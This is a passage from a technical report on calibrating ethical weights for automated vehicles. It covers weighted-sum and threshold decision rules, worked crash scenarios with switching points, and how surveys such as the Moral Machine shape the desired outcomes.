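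For the same combination of braking and steering, the first pedestrian's expected harm is 3.90 in the utilitarian results and 0 in the contractarian ones. This is probably because the planner looks several moves ahead. When an action leads to a later dilemma, the planner's harm estimate for that action includes the harms from the crash that the rule would select there. If so, changing a weight can also change the harm estimates, and calibrating the weights requires rerunning the planner for each candidate value. The switching points above hold only for the published figures.

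### Two profiles that need only a ranking

The moral profiles in the 2020 article by Evans and colleagues use a ranking of road users and a speed above which a crash counts as severe, instead of exchange rates between road users. The probability of serious injury at these threshold speeds is typically about 10 per cent. For crashes between cars, the thresholds are 7.78 metres per second from the front, 10.56 from the rear, 5.56 on the driver's side and 6.39 on the passenger's side. The threshold for pedestrians is 6.94 metres per second, based on a somewhat different injury score.

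Under risk-averse altruism, the car protects the highest-ranked road user as long as the crash would not be severe for its own passengers. The software first removes every action that would be too severe for the passengers. From the rest, it chooses the one with the lowest expected harm to the highest-ranked road user, breaking ties in favour of the passengers. If no actions remain, it minimises harm to the passengers instead.

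Under threshold egoism, the car protects its passengers until the risk to someone ranked above them becomes severe, and then it protects that person. Neither profile's results depend on how far a pedestrian ranks above a passenger.

Evans and colleagues apply the profiles to the street example, in which the automated car can hit another car, a pedestrian or a wall. The pedestrian ranks first, the people in the other car second and the automated car's passengers third.

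| Initial speed | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| 7.5 m/s (27 km/h) | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

At the higher speed, 54 km/h, every crash exceeds its limit. The altruistic car falls back on protecting its passengers and hits the pedestrian, because the passengers' expected harm is 2.46 in that crash, compared with 7.02 for hitting the other car and 12.64 for hitting the wall. The egoistic car hits the wall because it cannot protect its passengers without severe risk to someone ranked higher. At the lower speed, hitting the wall or the pedestrian stays below the limits, so the altruistic car protects others and the egoistic car protects its passengers. A buyer who chose threshold egoism for her own protection would therefore face more expected harm at 54 km/h than she would in the altruistic car.

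The definition of severity matters as much as the ranking. Evans and colleagues count a collision as severe if the difference in speed between the two vehicles before impact exceeds the limit. In the slower example this difference is 14.87 metres per second, so hitting the other car counts as severe. But the speed of the passengers in the heavier automated car would change by only about 5.1 metres per second, which is below the frontal limit.

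If the software tested that figure instead, hitting the other car would become admissible under risk-averse altruism. The pedestrian's expected harm would be 0.56 whether the vehicle hit the car or the wall, so the software would choose the car because the passengers' expected harm is lower, at 4.08 rather than 4.86. The people in the other car would face an expected harm of 9.76. They rank above the passengers, but their harm would not count because this profile considers only the top-ranked road user and the passengers.

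Strict ranking has a drawback even without such problems, because below the severity limit the altruistic car would accept any amount of harm to its passengers to reduce the pedestrian's harm even slightly. Both profiles also seem to conflict with the EU clause that people outside the vehicle must not be less protected than those inside, since each puts passengers first on one side of a limit. Whether a weighted sum could reproduce the profiles is a separate mathematical question.

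### The same weights in ordinary driving

The 2020 planner kept ethics out of normal driving and gave every collision the same cost, whoever was involved. In 2023 Evans and colleagues put weights into the score that the planner uses all the time. For a move without a collision, it amounts to:

score = progress − traffic-code penalties − the sum of weight × closeness penalty for each nearby road user

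The closeness penalty applies when the planner predicts that someone will enter a safety zone around the car, and it is larger if the person and the car are getting closer to each other. If a move ends in a collision, the score is a fixed collision penalty multiplied by the weight of the person hit.

An example with invented numbers is a car behind a cyclist. Passing close earns 5 points for progress and has a closeness penalty of 1. Passing wide earns 4 points and has a penalty of 0.2, and staying behind earns 1 point with no penalty. Each option's score is its progress points minus the penalty multiplied by the cyclist's weight. If the weight is 1, the scores are 4, 3.8 and 1, and the car passes close. If it is 2, the scores are 3, 3.6 and 1, and the car passes wide. If it is 20, the scores are −15, 0 and 1, and the car never passes. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) describes the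 extreme form of this problem, in which a system that gives progress the lowest weight may learn never to move.

The advantage of this approach is that it affects every journey, and a car that leaves more room will also get into fewer dilemmas. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) points out that ethical models have often concentrated on rare emergencies and neglected routine choices such as overtaking cyclists.

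There is some evidence that counting other road users' risk helps protect them. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) simulated 683 traffic scenarios in which a car balanced progress against its own risk, other road users' risk, or the average of the two. Using the average instead of only the car's own risk cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent and raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent.

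The car performed worst overall when it counted only other people's risk. At T-junctions, its average distance to the nearest road user was 3 to 12 per cent smaller than when it counted only its own risk. The other vehicles did not react to the car, and Tolksdorf and colleagues set by hand how well the other drivers could predict its movements, so the percentages may not carry over to real traffic. They also compared only these three settings and gave no class of road user extra weight. Still, the results suggest that a higher weight for others does not always give them more space.

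Using the same weights in the crash formula and the driving score causes problems. Only the ratios between weights matter in the crash formula, so multiplying every weight by ten changes nothing. In the driving score, it makes the penalties for driving close to others ten times larger but leaves the score for progress unchanged, so the car drives far more cautiously. A cyclist's weight in the driving score sets how much passenger time to give up to leave the cyclist more space. This has no obvious connection to how many units of injury to a passenger equal one unit of injury to a cyclist.

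Fragility makes the mismatch worse. The driving score penalizes closeness and collision equally for a pedestrian and a truck, so only the weight can account for pedestrians being easier to hurt. In a crash, the harm estimate is supposed to do that. A single weight used in both settings would either count fragility twice in a crash or ignore it in ordinary driving. The chapter uses different symbols for the two weights, and it is sensible to calibrate them separately, even if both start from the same ranking.

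The closeness penalty is also only a stand-in for danger. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications on systems that learn to drive from numerical rewards. In 13 of them, the reward encouraged habits that usually go with good driving, such as increasing the distance from other vehicles, instead of measuring good outcomes. Rewarding such habits can discourage safe driving. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. If a penalty is flawed, a large valence weight increases the effect of the flaw.

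Knox and colleagues recommend checking what crash risk a reward implies is acceptable. Suppose a completed trip earns 10 points, a collision loses 1,000 and staying parked earns nothing. Driving then scores better on average than staying parked if the car crashes on fewer than one trip in 101. If pedestrians have a weight of 2, the threshold for hitting one is one trip in 201. Setting that weight therefore also means accepting, for the same trip, about twice the risk of hitting another car as of hitting a pedestrian.

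### Constant weights, limits and strict priorities

The choice of rule should follow from the behaviour that people want.

| Desired behaviour | Suitable rule |
|---|---|
| Passengers bear a little more harm if that spares a pedestrian much more | Weighted sum |
| Nobody suffers a far worse injury than necessary | Smallest largest weighted harm |
| Passengers risk bruises for others, but not serious injury | Severity limit, as in risk-averse altruism |
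| The car never drives onto the pavement | Removing the action from the options |
| Cyclists get more room | Weight in the ordinary-driving score |

Constant weights suit gradual trade-offs. Errors near their switching points are also fairly harmless by the rule's own standard. At a pedestrian weight of 2.39, the two crashes in the simulation have equal weighted totals, so a small error in the harm estimates leads to an option that is about as good. A severity limit lacks this property. Under risk-averse altruism, a predicted wall impact of 7.7 metres per second could send the car into the wall, while a prediction of 7.9 sends it into the pedestrian. Sensors and crash models are unlikely to be that accurate, so a limit needs a strong justification, such as a real difference between minor and disabling injuries.

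Limits can also apply to a car's driving as a whole. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, train a car to drive efficiently while keeping its accumulated ethical risk below a set limit. This risk combines the probability of a collision with its severity. The designers choose the limit, and training automatically adjusts the penalty for exceeding it, which determines the weight on risk. The limit applies to an average over many drives, so a single drive can exceed it.

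An absolute prohibition calls for strict priority, where no improvement on a lower rule can make up for a worse violation of a higher one. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) put the car's rules in order of priority, an approach they used on nuTonomy's self-driving cars.

Engineers often imitate a strict order of priorities with very large weights, so that the car solves one problem instead of several in a row. *The Ethical Decision Head*, for instance, includes a penalty of 100 for deliberately using pedestrians as obstacles, which is meant to exceed any reward the car could earn. The penalty belongs to a set of explicit ethical terms that are off by default. Even when it is on, it works as a prohibition only if the other options cannot carry penalties of a similar size.

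Large weights are an unreliable substitute for a strict order of priorities. In *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) calculated which weights would make a simulated vehicle act exactly as if it followed a strict order of safety, traffic law and comfort. No drive had a single set of weights that worked at every sampled moment. In one drive sampled ten times a second, suitable weights existed at 83 of 144 usable moments, but they usually stopped working by the next sample and never lasted longer than 0.3 seconds. The customary ratio of 100 to 10 to 1 did not help either, because the weights that worked were nearly equal in nine of eleven types of scenario.

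Applying the priorities one after another avoids the problem but takes longer. In unoptimised research software, Hajieghrary and colleagues measured a median of 10.85 seconds per decision, compared with 1.14 seconds for a weighted sum. Their method ranks rules rather than people, so the figures do not transfer directly to valences. Still, the results suggest that a society that wants an absolute priority should have it programmed as a strict ordering rather than through weights.

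A rule can combine these elements. De Moura and colleagues propose adding rules of duty to their planner as a next step, on the general moral ground that some actions can be unjustifiable even when they minimise harm. One way to do this is to remove those actions first and apply a weighted sum to the rest. Removing an action adds no number to calibrate, but setting a limit does. The contractarian rule, for example, needs a danger threshold as well as the weights. The threshold can also stop the weights from affecting the choice. With a threshold of 3 in the simulation, the car hits the pedestrian at every pedestrian weight, so that situation cannot help calibrate her weight.

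## Choosing the benchmark scenarios

A scenario can help set a valence weight only if it specifies the expected harm to each person under every action. Short descriptions of traffic dilemmas seldom do. For example, Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023), in *Self-driving but guided by people*, analysed 1,502 British survey responses about a self-driving shuttle bus. One statement was that the bus should take emergency action to avoid a pedestrian who unexpectedly stepped into the road, even if that risked injuring passengers. Average agreement was 6.96 on a scale from 0 to 10.

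That suggests moderate support for protecting the pedestrian, but nobody can turn it into a weight because the statement leaves out the speed of the bus and the likelihood and severity of passenger injuries. One person may have pictured bruises and another broken necks. Reed and colleagues suspect that some answers differed because people understood the scenarios differently.

### What a scenario must specify

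A complete specification covers the road layout, the speeds, the people present and their classes, every action the vehicle can take, the possible results of each action and their probabilities, and the harm to each person in each result. It should also state who has the right of way and who caused the danger. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023) lists road conditions that are easy to forget, such as a slippery surface, fog, the type of guardrail and parked vehicles that block the view. These belong in the specification because they change the probabilities or the injuries.

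*Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) proposes using impact speed to predict how severe injuries would be, instead of treating survival and death as the only outcomes. The model below adapts a case from that paper in which a vehicle with two occupants must hit either a pedestrian or a rigid barrier. The numbers here are invented.

| Item | Specification |
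|---|---|
| Road | Two-way street with one lane each way and a 50 km/h limit; a concrete barrier closes the opposite lane for roadworks |
| Conditions | Dry, daylight; a parked van hides the pedestrian until she steps out |
| People | Two belted adults in the automated car, one adult on foot |
| Speed and distance | Car at 50 km/h; pedestrian steps out 11 metres ahead |
| Right of way | The car's; there is no crossing here |
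| Cause of the danger | The pedestrian did not look; the car was obeying the limit |
| Action 1: brake and stay in lane | Probability 0.9: hits the pedestrian at 8 m/s. Probability 0.1: she gets clear |
| Action 2: brake and steer into the barrier | Probability 0.9: hits the barrier at 9 m/s. Probability 0.1: slides straight on and hits the pedestrian at 8 m/s |
| Other actions | None; parked vans line the near side |
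| Probability of serious injury | Pedestrian at 8 m/s: 0.2. Each passenger at 9 m/s: 0.1 |
| Harm | Pedestrian: 8 ÷ 0.8 = 10. Each passenger: 9 ÷ 0.9 = 10 |
| Decision rule | Weighted sum, with passengers weighted at 1 |
| Desired outcome | Blank until the people setting the weights have chosen it |

If the car stays in its lane, the pedestrian's expected harm is 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the passengers' is zero, because the harm model assumes that hitting a pedestrian does not slow a car. If the car steers into the barrier, each passenger's expected harm is 9, which makes 18 for the two of them, and the pedestrian's is 0.1 × 10 = 1. With a pedestrian weight of *w*, the totals are 9*w* for staying in lane and 18 + *w* for steering. They are equal when

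*w* = extra harm to the passengers ÷ harm spared the pedestrian = 18 ÷ (9 − 1) = 2.25

The car hits the pedestrian if the weight is below 2.25 and heads for the barrier if it is above. Leaving out the small chance that the car slides straight on would have put the switching point at 18 ÷ 9 = 2, so scenarios need to include even unlikely outcomes.

This calculation leaves out right of way and blame, which will probably affect what people want the car to do. Suppose the same pedestrian is on a marked crossing with a green light, and every speed, probability and injury stays the same. The totals are still 9*w* and 18 + *w*. If people want the car to hit the barrier for the lawful pedestrian but not for the careless one, no single pedestrian weight can produce both outcomes. The calculation would need a separate class for pedestrians who have right of way, or a separate rule about fault. A set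 of scenarios with only careless pedestrians would hide this problem and produce a weight that is too low for lawful ones.

Changing one fact at a time is a good way to find such hidden influences. Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) did this in *All things equal*, in interviews with 46 experts involved in designing, deploying or regulating automated vehicles. They asked for opinions on two cases resembling the trolley problem, then altered the details to learn which changes would make the experts reconsider.

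### Which scenarios narrow the range

If the model scenario had an empty lane instead of the barrier, steering would spare everyone. The car would steer at any positive pedestrian weight, so the scenario would be useless for calibration, although a car that failed it would be dangerous. A scenario is also uninformative if its switching point lies outside the weights still under consideration. In the European Union, where people outside the vehicle may not count for less than its passengers, a scenario that switches at 0.5 cannot narrow the range.

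A useful scenario puts two classes of road user in conflict, and the vehicle's decision switches when the ratio of their weights is near the value in doubt. In the model scenario, changing the number of passengers changes the ratio at which the decision switches.

| Passengers | Total if the car stays in lane | Total if it steers into the barrier | Switching point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9*w* | 9 + *w* | 1.125 |
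| 2 | 9*w* | 18 + *w* | 2.25 |
| 3 | 9*w* | 27 + *w* | 3.375 |

Suppose the people setting the weights want a car with one passenger to hit the barrier and a car with three passengers to stay in its lane. The first choice requires a pedestrian weight above 1.125, and the second requires one below 3.375. With two passengers, the car's decision switches at 2.25, the midpoint of this range, so choosing either outcome halves the range. A scenario with ten passengers would switch at 11.25 and wouldn't narrow the range, because every weight still in it already keeps that car in its lane.

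Errors in the harm estimates limit how precisely the scenarios can determine a weight. If the estimate of the passengers' harm is 10 per cent too high or too low, the switching point of 2.25 should be about 2.03 or 2.48, so adding scenarios to separate a weight of 2.2 from one of 2.3 would be a waste of effort.

Varying the number of passengers also has a drawback, because people may simply count people rather than weigh harm. A scenario with one passenger whose harm in the barrier crash is 20 instead of 10 can check for this. The expected harm is again 18 and the switching point is again 2.25. The weighted sum therefore cannot express the view of someone who wants the car to protect two passengers from moderate harm but not one passenger from severe harm, or the reverse.

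The decision rule also affects which scenarios are informative. If the car minimises the largest weighted harm to any one person, extra passengers make no difference, and the car's choice switches at a pedestrian weight of 1 in all three versions in the table. No weight would then make the car hit the barrier with one passenger but stay in its lane with three. Scenarios therefore have to be chosen after the rule, or at least rechecked whenever the rule changes.

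With more than two classes of road user, each weight needs its own conflict scenario. Scenarios that set pedestrians against the car's own passengers can't determine the weight for people in other cars, however many are used. For example, suppose that hitting a wall gives the car's one passenger an expected harm of 10, while hitting another car gives him 4 and its driver 5. The weighted totals are 10 and 4 + 5*w*, where *w* is now the weight for people in other cars, so the decision switches at *w* = 1.2. The passenger gets hurt either way, so only the difference of 6 in his expected harm matters.

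### Where scenarios can come from

Crash databases have the advantage of describing real events, but each record gives only the outcome of the action the driver took. Somebody has to reconstruct what the other actions would have done to each person. Serious crashes are overrepresented because people often don't report minor ones, and near misses rarely appear. The records also reflect human failings, such as driving drunk or looking at a phone. An automated vehicle will avoid many of these crashes and may have others that no human driver would.

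According to Evans and colleagues, detailed data on severity exist mainly in private crash databases, so it would be hard for outsiders to check scenarios drawn from them. Collecting more ordinary driving data would help only a little, because collisions are rare and, as Reed and colleagues point out, no set of recorded situations can cover every possibility.

Engineers already have catalogues of scenarios for safety testing. Guidelines from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, for example, compare automated vehicles with a competent and careful driver when another car cuts in, or when the car ahead pulls out of the lane or slows down. Suryana and colleagues call these cases ethically straightforward because everyone benefits from the same behaviour. They are therefore poor benchmarks for ethical weights, even though they work well as safety tests.

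Standard test procedures can supply realistic speeds and distances. Adding a motorcyclist close behind the automated car turns a simple emergency stop into a conflict, because harder braking protects the people ahead but endangers the rider. *Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles* lists other standards with test procedures that could serve the same purpose, including one for detecting cyclists and one for steering around a collision. ISO 34503, which *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (2025) cites, provides a uniform way to describe the operating conditions of test scenarios.

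The standard with the most promising title is ISO 39003, *Road traffic safety (RTS)* (2023), which gives guidance on ethical considerations for autonomous vehicles. It has a clause on protecting other road users and another on unavoidable collisions with them, each about a page long. Both fall under driving action policies, which the standard defines as statements that must be true before the vehicle acts. The standard therefore rules actions out rather than weighting harms.

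Neither clause gives an official answer for a benchmark, because the standard's scope excludes guidance on desired outcomes and sets no requirements for the results of ethical decisions. The committee seems to have started with a larger aim. *Case Study 3*, an account by committee member Dorn, includes "possible outcomes of those decisions" among the things the standard was meant to address. After nine working drafts between October 2019 and January 2022, the committee produced guidelines that manufacturers may choose to certify themselves against.

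The standard also applies only to level 5 vehicles, which can drive themselves wherever a human could, so it doesn't cover robotaxis that keep to a mapped area. Its list of driving action policies is still useful for checking whether a benchmark set has left out a type of situation, such as changing lanes, negotiating with other road users or making way for an ambulance.

The survey by Reed and colleagues comes closer to benchmark scenarios because respondents judged specific actions. Besides the pedestrian who steps out, its statements cover protecting passengers in an unavoidable collision at the expense of other road users, pulling into a smaller gap to make up time, and crossing double white lines. Respondents mostly agreed that the bus should not cross the lines to overtake a cyclist doing 14 mph (average 7.68), but also that it should break the rules to avoid a collision (average 7.32).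 To reflect these views, a benchmark set needs some cases where the vehicle should follow the rules and others where it should break them for safety.

All the statements concern one urban shuttle bus, which limits how far they apply to private cars. Bus passengers may be standing without seat belts, so hard braking could hurt them even if the bus hits nothing. This conflict between the safety of passengers and pedestrians is much more common than a choice between hitting a person and hitting a wall, and it belongs in any benchmark set for buses. Reed and colleagues propose a useful next step, in which people watch tightly controlled simulations of a vehicle's behaviour and rate how acceptable it is.

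Invented dilemmas give the designer complete control, including over where the switching point falls. But they tend to allow only two actions, treat death as certain, and leave out the seconds before, when the car might have slowed down.

| Source | Over-represents | Omits |
|---|---|---|
| Crash databases | Serious crashes and human errors | Near misses and the results of actions not taken |
| Engineering catalogues | Cases in which one action is best for everyone | Conflicts between people |
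| ISO 39003 | Fully driverless vehicles | Desired outcomes |
| Survey by Reed and colleagues | Urban buses | Injury probabilities and severity |
| Invented dilemmas | Certain deaths and two-way choices | How the danger arose |

It makes sense to combine existing and constructed scenarios. The designer can take the street layout from a crash record or test catalogue, then adjust the speeds or the people present until the switching point falls within the range where the weight is in doubt. The specification should record each adjustment, because a designer can steer the result by choosing where to place the switching point.

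### The dispute over trolley cases

Some philosophers and engineers doubt that crash dilemmas should have any influence on how cars behave. Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that programming a car differs from the trolley problem in three ways. Many people decide together how to program the car, well in advance, while in the trolley problem one person decides on the spot. Programming a car also involves moral and legal responsibility, which the trolley problem leaves out. Finally, the outcomes of a real crash are uncertain, whereas the person at the switch knows exactly who will die.

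Johannes Himmelreich's 2018 article *Never mind the trolley* focuses on mundane situations that happen all the time, such as approaching a crosswalk with limited visibility or turning left across oncoming traffic. Because a manufacturer decides how a whole fleet handles these situations, rather than case by case as a human driver does, a slight bias against pedestrians would recur at every crosswalk.

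The complaint about certainty is probably the most damaging to calibration. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* describes how debates about unavoidable collisions set the probability of a crash to one and discuss only its severity, while engineers concentrate on reducing the probability. Yet every ordinary manoeuvre shifts risk between people, and that risk depends on both probability and severity. Noah Goodall has likewise urged a move from trolley problems to risk management, but his *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020, first published in 2014) argues that even perfectly functioning automated vehicles will crash and that some of those crashes will require complex ethical decisions. Evans and colleagues agree, arguing that one unpredictable act in a busy city can set off a chain of events that no vehicle could foresee.

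In *Why trolley problems matter for the ethics of automated vehicles* (2020), Geoff Keeling defends the thought experiments. (Suryana and colleagues cite him among the critics, apparently by mistake.) He replies, roughly, that a case doesn't have to happen to be useful. Designers need moral principles for distributing harm, and a simplified case can show whether a principle is acceptable by removing everything else that might sway the judgement.

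For calibration, this answers the objection about rarity well, because people's responses to a scenario that never occurs can still show that they think harm to a pedestrian should count at least twice as much as harm to a passenger. It answers the objection about certainty less well, because people may refuse to let a car run someone down and yet accept a small chance of the same injury, as everyone who drives past a school does.

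The weighted sum makes this testable. Suppose every collision probability in the model scenario is a hundred times smaller. The totals become 0.09*w* and 0.18 + 0.01*w*, and the switching point is still 2.25. Anyone whose preferred action changes between the two versions does not weigh risk according to the formula, and a weight taken from the near-certain crash would be wrong for ordinary risks. A benchmark set should include several such pairs. If the answers within each pair agree, trolley cases are a convenient way to set weights; otherwise, the critics are right about this use of them.

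Realistic probabilities are hard to obtain. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) presents a planner that distributes risk in every kind of driving, not only in emergencies. Its risk estimates account only for uncertainty about what other road users will do, and omit other sources such as sensor errors and skidding. A stated risk of one in a thousand may be just as artificial as a trolley case, even though it makes a scenario look more realistic.

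### Everyday cases

The interview study by Suryana and colleagues shows what a benchmark from ordinary driving might look like. They contacted 35 experts on automated vehicles and interviewed 18, 12 from universities and 6 from industry, nearly all based in the Netherlands, the United States or Britain. The experts first described what a vehicle should consider when planning a manoeuvre. They then watched a video in which an automated car comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The passenger has an important meeting. The car is not allowed to cross the solid double yellow lines into the opposite lane, which is currently empty, and no safe place to pass is in sight.

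Suryana and colleagues identified thirteen kinds of reason in the answers to the open questions, including safety, compliance with the law, fairness, comfort, efficiency and the environment. In the cyclist case, only one expert, who was also the only one with a background in law, explicitly argued that the car should stay behind. Several others thought it should overtake even if it had to cross the lines. They worried that a car moving slowly behind a bicycle would frustrate the drivers following it, make the cyclist nervous and perhaps cause accidents.

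Some experts expected the car to follow the cyclist because overtaking is risky, while others wanted it to overtake because holding up traffic is risky. The specification must therefore include the queue behind the car and the chance of an oncoming vehicle before "the safest action" can serve as a desired outcome. The experts also filled gaps in the description with their own assumptions. One assumed that British law allows drivers to overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 mph, and several assumed that a human driver would take over. A benchmark has to state the local rule and whether anyone in the car can drive.

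Suryana and colleagues condense the answers into three guidelines. Safety always comes first. Where strict compliance with the law gets in the way of comfort, efficiency or the environment, the car should do the practical thing as long as it remains fully safe. The car should obey the law by default, with limited exceptions when a more important value requires them. This reasonably summarizes what the experts thought, but the sample was small, and the questions about the video asked what the road users *would* do. Opinions about what the car *should* do came only from experts who volunteered them.

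A later part of the interview, whose results are left for future work, is closer to calibration. The experts ranked three manoeuvres: staying behind the cyclist, squeezing past in the same lane, and overtaking in the opposite lane. Ranking three actions can reveal more than choosing between two. But the descriptions included whose interests each manoeuvre ignored, for example that squeezing past disregards the cyclist's wish to feel safe. A benchmark should give the gap in metres and the delay in seconds, and let the people judging the manoeuvre decide whose interests it ignores.

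Everyday cases help to set the separate weight in the ordinary-driving score, and one case can give both a lower and an upper bound. In the earlier example of a car behind a cyclist with weight *w*, passing close scores 5 − *w*, passing wide scores 4 − 0.2*w*, and staying behind scores 1. If the car should pass wide, that option must score higher than passing close, which requires a weight above 1.25, and higher than staying behind, which requires a weight below 15.

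Double lines change the result. If passing wide means crossing them and the score deducts 2 points for that, passing wide scores 2 − 0.2*w* and wins only if the cyclist's weight is between 3.75 and 5. With a deduction of 3 points, no positive weight makes the car pass wide. Researchers therefore have to settle the penalty for breaking the traffic rule before they can infer the cyclist's weight from a case like this.

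## Deciding the desired outcome in each scenario

The model scenario still needs a desired outcome. If the people setting the weights decide that the car should stay in its lane and probably hit the careless pedestrian, her weight has to be below 2.25, and if they decide that it should steer its two passengers into the barrier, her weight has to be above 2.25. The calculation works just as well with a poorly considered answer as with a good one. Once designers have settled the classes and the decision rule, the moral content of the weights comes from these answers, not from the fitting.

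### Four answers to one scenario

The desired outcome could come from moral theory, traffic law, experts or the public. Moral theory is the easiest to try, because anyone can apply a principle to the harm figures. A utilitarian who counts everyone equally wants the car to stay in its lane, because the total expected harm is 9 if it stays and 19 if it steers. Someone who cares only about the largest harm to any one person has no preference, because that harm is 9 either way. Someone who thinks people should bear the risks of the rides they choose will probably want the car to steer.

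Traffic law gives a partial answer. The EU's approval rules require a pedestrian weight of at least 1, which allows either action here. UN Regulation No. 157, on lane-keeping systems, is more specific. According to Hölzer's (2025) summary in *Enter Technico*, the vehicle may swerve only if that is at least as safe for its occupants and other road users as braking, causes no collision with anyone in its predicted path, and does not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably. Steering into the barrier fails the first condition because the passengers would be safe if the car stayed in its lane. But the regulation covers systems that can hand control back to a human, so it is only a guide for a driverless car.

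Hölzer, himself an expert, would have the car brake in its lane. He works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz and wrote the article as a doctoral candidate in Hamburg. Other experts may well disagree, as they did in the interviews about the cyclist and the double lines.

The public's answer differs between surveys. Respondents to the British shuttle-bus survey leaned towards protecting a pedestrian who steps out, even at some risk to passengers. In the much larger Moral Machine survey, people strongly preferred to save the larger group and moderately preferred to save people who were obeying the law. Both preferences favour the two passengers.

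| Source | Answer | Pedestrian weight that produces it in a weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian theory | Stay in lane | Below 2.25 |
| Smallest largest harm | Tie | Exactly 2.25 |
| Riders bear the risks of the ride | Steer | Above 2.25 |
| EU approval rules | Either | At least 1 |
| UN Regulation 157 | Stay in lane | Below 2.25 |
| Hölzer | Stay in lane | Below 2.25 |
| Moral Machine | Probably stay in lane | Below 2.25 |
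| Shuttle-bus survey | Leans towards steering | Above 2.25 |

Public and official answers can also conflict. *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* (Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues, 2018) found that people were willing to swerve onto a sidewalk if this saved more lives, but the German Ethics Commission has a rule against sacrificing uninvolved people.

Hölzer's article reviews a book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, who propose a way to combine the sources. Under their method, a policy gains support the more it reflects public preferences and the better it fits established moral theories, with human rights as the tiebreaker. This works fairly well for age, where surveys and theories conflict and the right to equality favours ignoring age. Hölzer objects that the method barely specifies how to weigh public opinion against theory, and that human rights may exclude some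 options without determining which of the rest to choose. The barrier scenario supports the second objection, since a ban on discrimination hardly settles whether a pedestrian should come before two passengers.

### What the Moral Machine asked

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories through a game-like website. Each screen showed two possible outcomes for an automated car about to crash, and visitors clicked on the one they thought was better. In the published example, a car with failed brakes can either stay on course and kill three elderly people crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The site varied nine factors, including age, the number of people and whether pedestrians were crossing legally, so that the researchers could estimate each one's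 effect separately.

The strongest preferences were for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of being saved was 0.49 higher for the young than for the old, so visitors saved the young roughly three times out of four. The preference for pedestrians over passengers, which matters most for weights based on road-user type, was weak.

Awad and colleagues then found three clusters among the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. The preference for saving the young was weaker in an Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a Southern cluster, made up mainly of Latin American countries and places with French influence. Respondents in the Southern cluster also strongly preferred saving women. The preference for pedestrians was about equally weak in all three clusters, so regional differences may matter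 less for a pedestrian weight than for an age weight.

The visitors selected themselves, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as definitive evidence of what societies want. The site's dilemmas also presented every death as certain. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021) asked people to program a car to save either five pedestrians or its driver. Most saved the pedestrians, but their choices shifted with the perceived risk of injury. Choices made when death is certain are therefore poor evidence for the barrier scenario, in which even serious injury is unlikely.

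### How the answer options change the result

Visitors to the Moral Machine could not answer that the car should ignore a difference between people. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain about one feature at a time. About half had to choose which group the car should kill, and the rest could also choose to treat both groups equally. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent saved the women, but 97.9 per cent of those who could choose equal treatment did so.

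Equal treatment was also the most common answer when the choice was between pedestrians and passengers. The natural way to express this in a weighted sum is to give both groups a weight of 1, which keeps the car in its lane in the barrier scenario. A designer who relied on the two-option answers would have started from a preference for pedestrians and given them a weight above 1.

In their reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues point out that the third option did not contain the word "kill", and that "Indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe the same policy and attract fewer votes. Bigman and Gray had already run a second study, with 843 Americans, in which the third option was to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. On lawfulness,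 53.1 per cent preferred to save people who obeyed the law.

The reply also reports unpublished Moral Machine data from 585,531 visitors who set a slider for each factor, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Equal treatment was the most common answer for pedestrians against passengers, which agrees with Bigman and Gray, but not for age, number of lives or lawfulness. However, the sliders started at positions estimated from each visitor's earlier choices, which may have nudged people towards repeating those choices.

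Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* that most people want impartiality, meaning that personal characteristics should not influence the choice. They add that a car told to treat people equally still needs a further rule to decide what to do. In their study, 102 people faced dilemmas about age, gender and social status in which the third option was a definite rule. Participants chose that option 76 per cent of the time when the car would stay on course, 67 per cent when it would choose at random, and 61 per cent when it would alternate between victims.

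Age shows best how much the options matter.

| Survey | Third option | Result for young against old |
|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues, main survey | None | Strong preference for the young |
| Bigman and Gray, first study | Treat equally | 77.3% chose it |
| Bigman and Gray, second study | Ignore personal features | 61.1% chose it |
| Paulo and colleagues | Stay on course, random choice or alternation | 41.2% chose it; 58.8% saved the young |

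Recording only the majority answer would give a benchmark "ignore age" from either of Bigman and Gray's studies and "save the young" from the other two. The samples differ, and 102 people is a small sample, but the wording probably explains much of the difference in answers.

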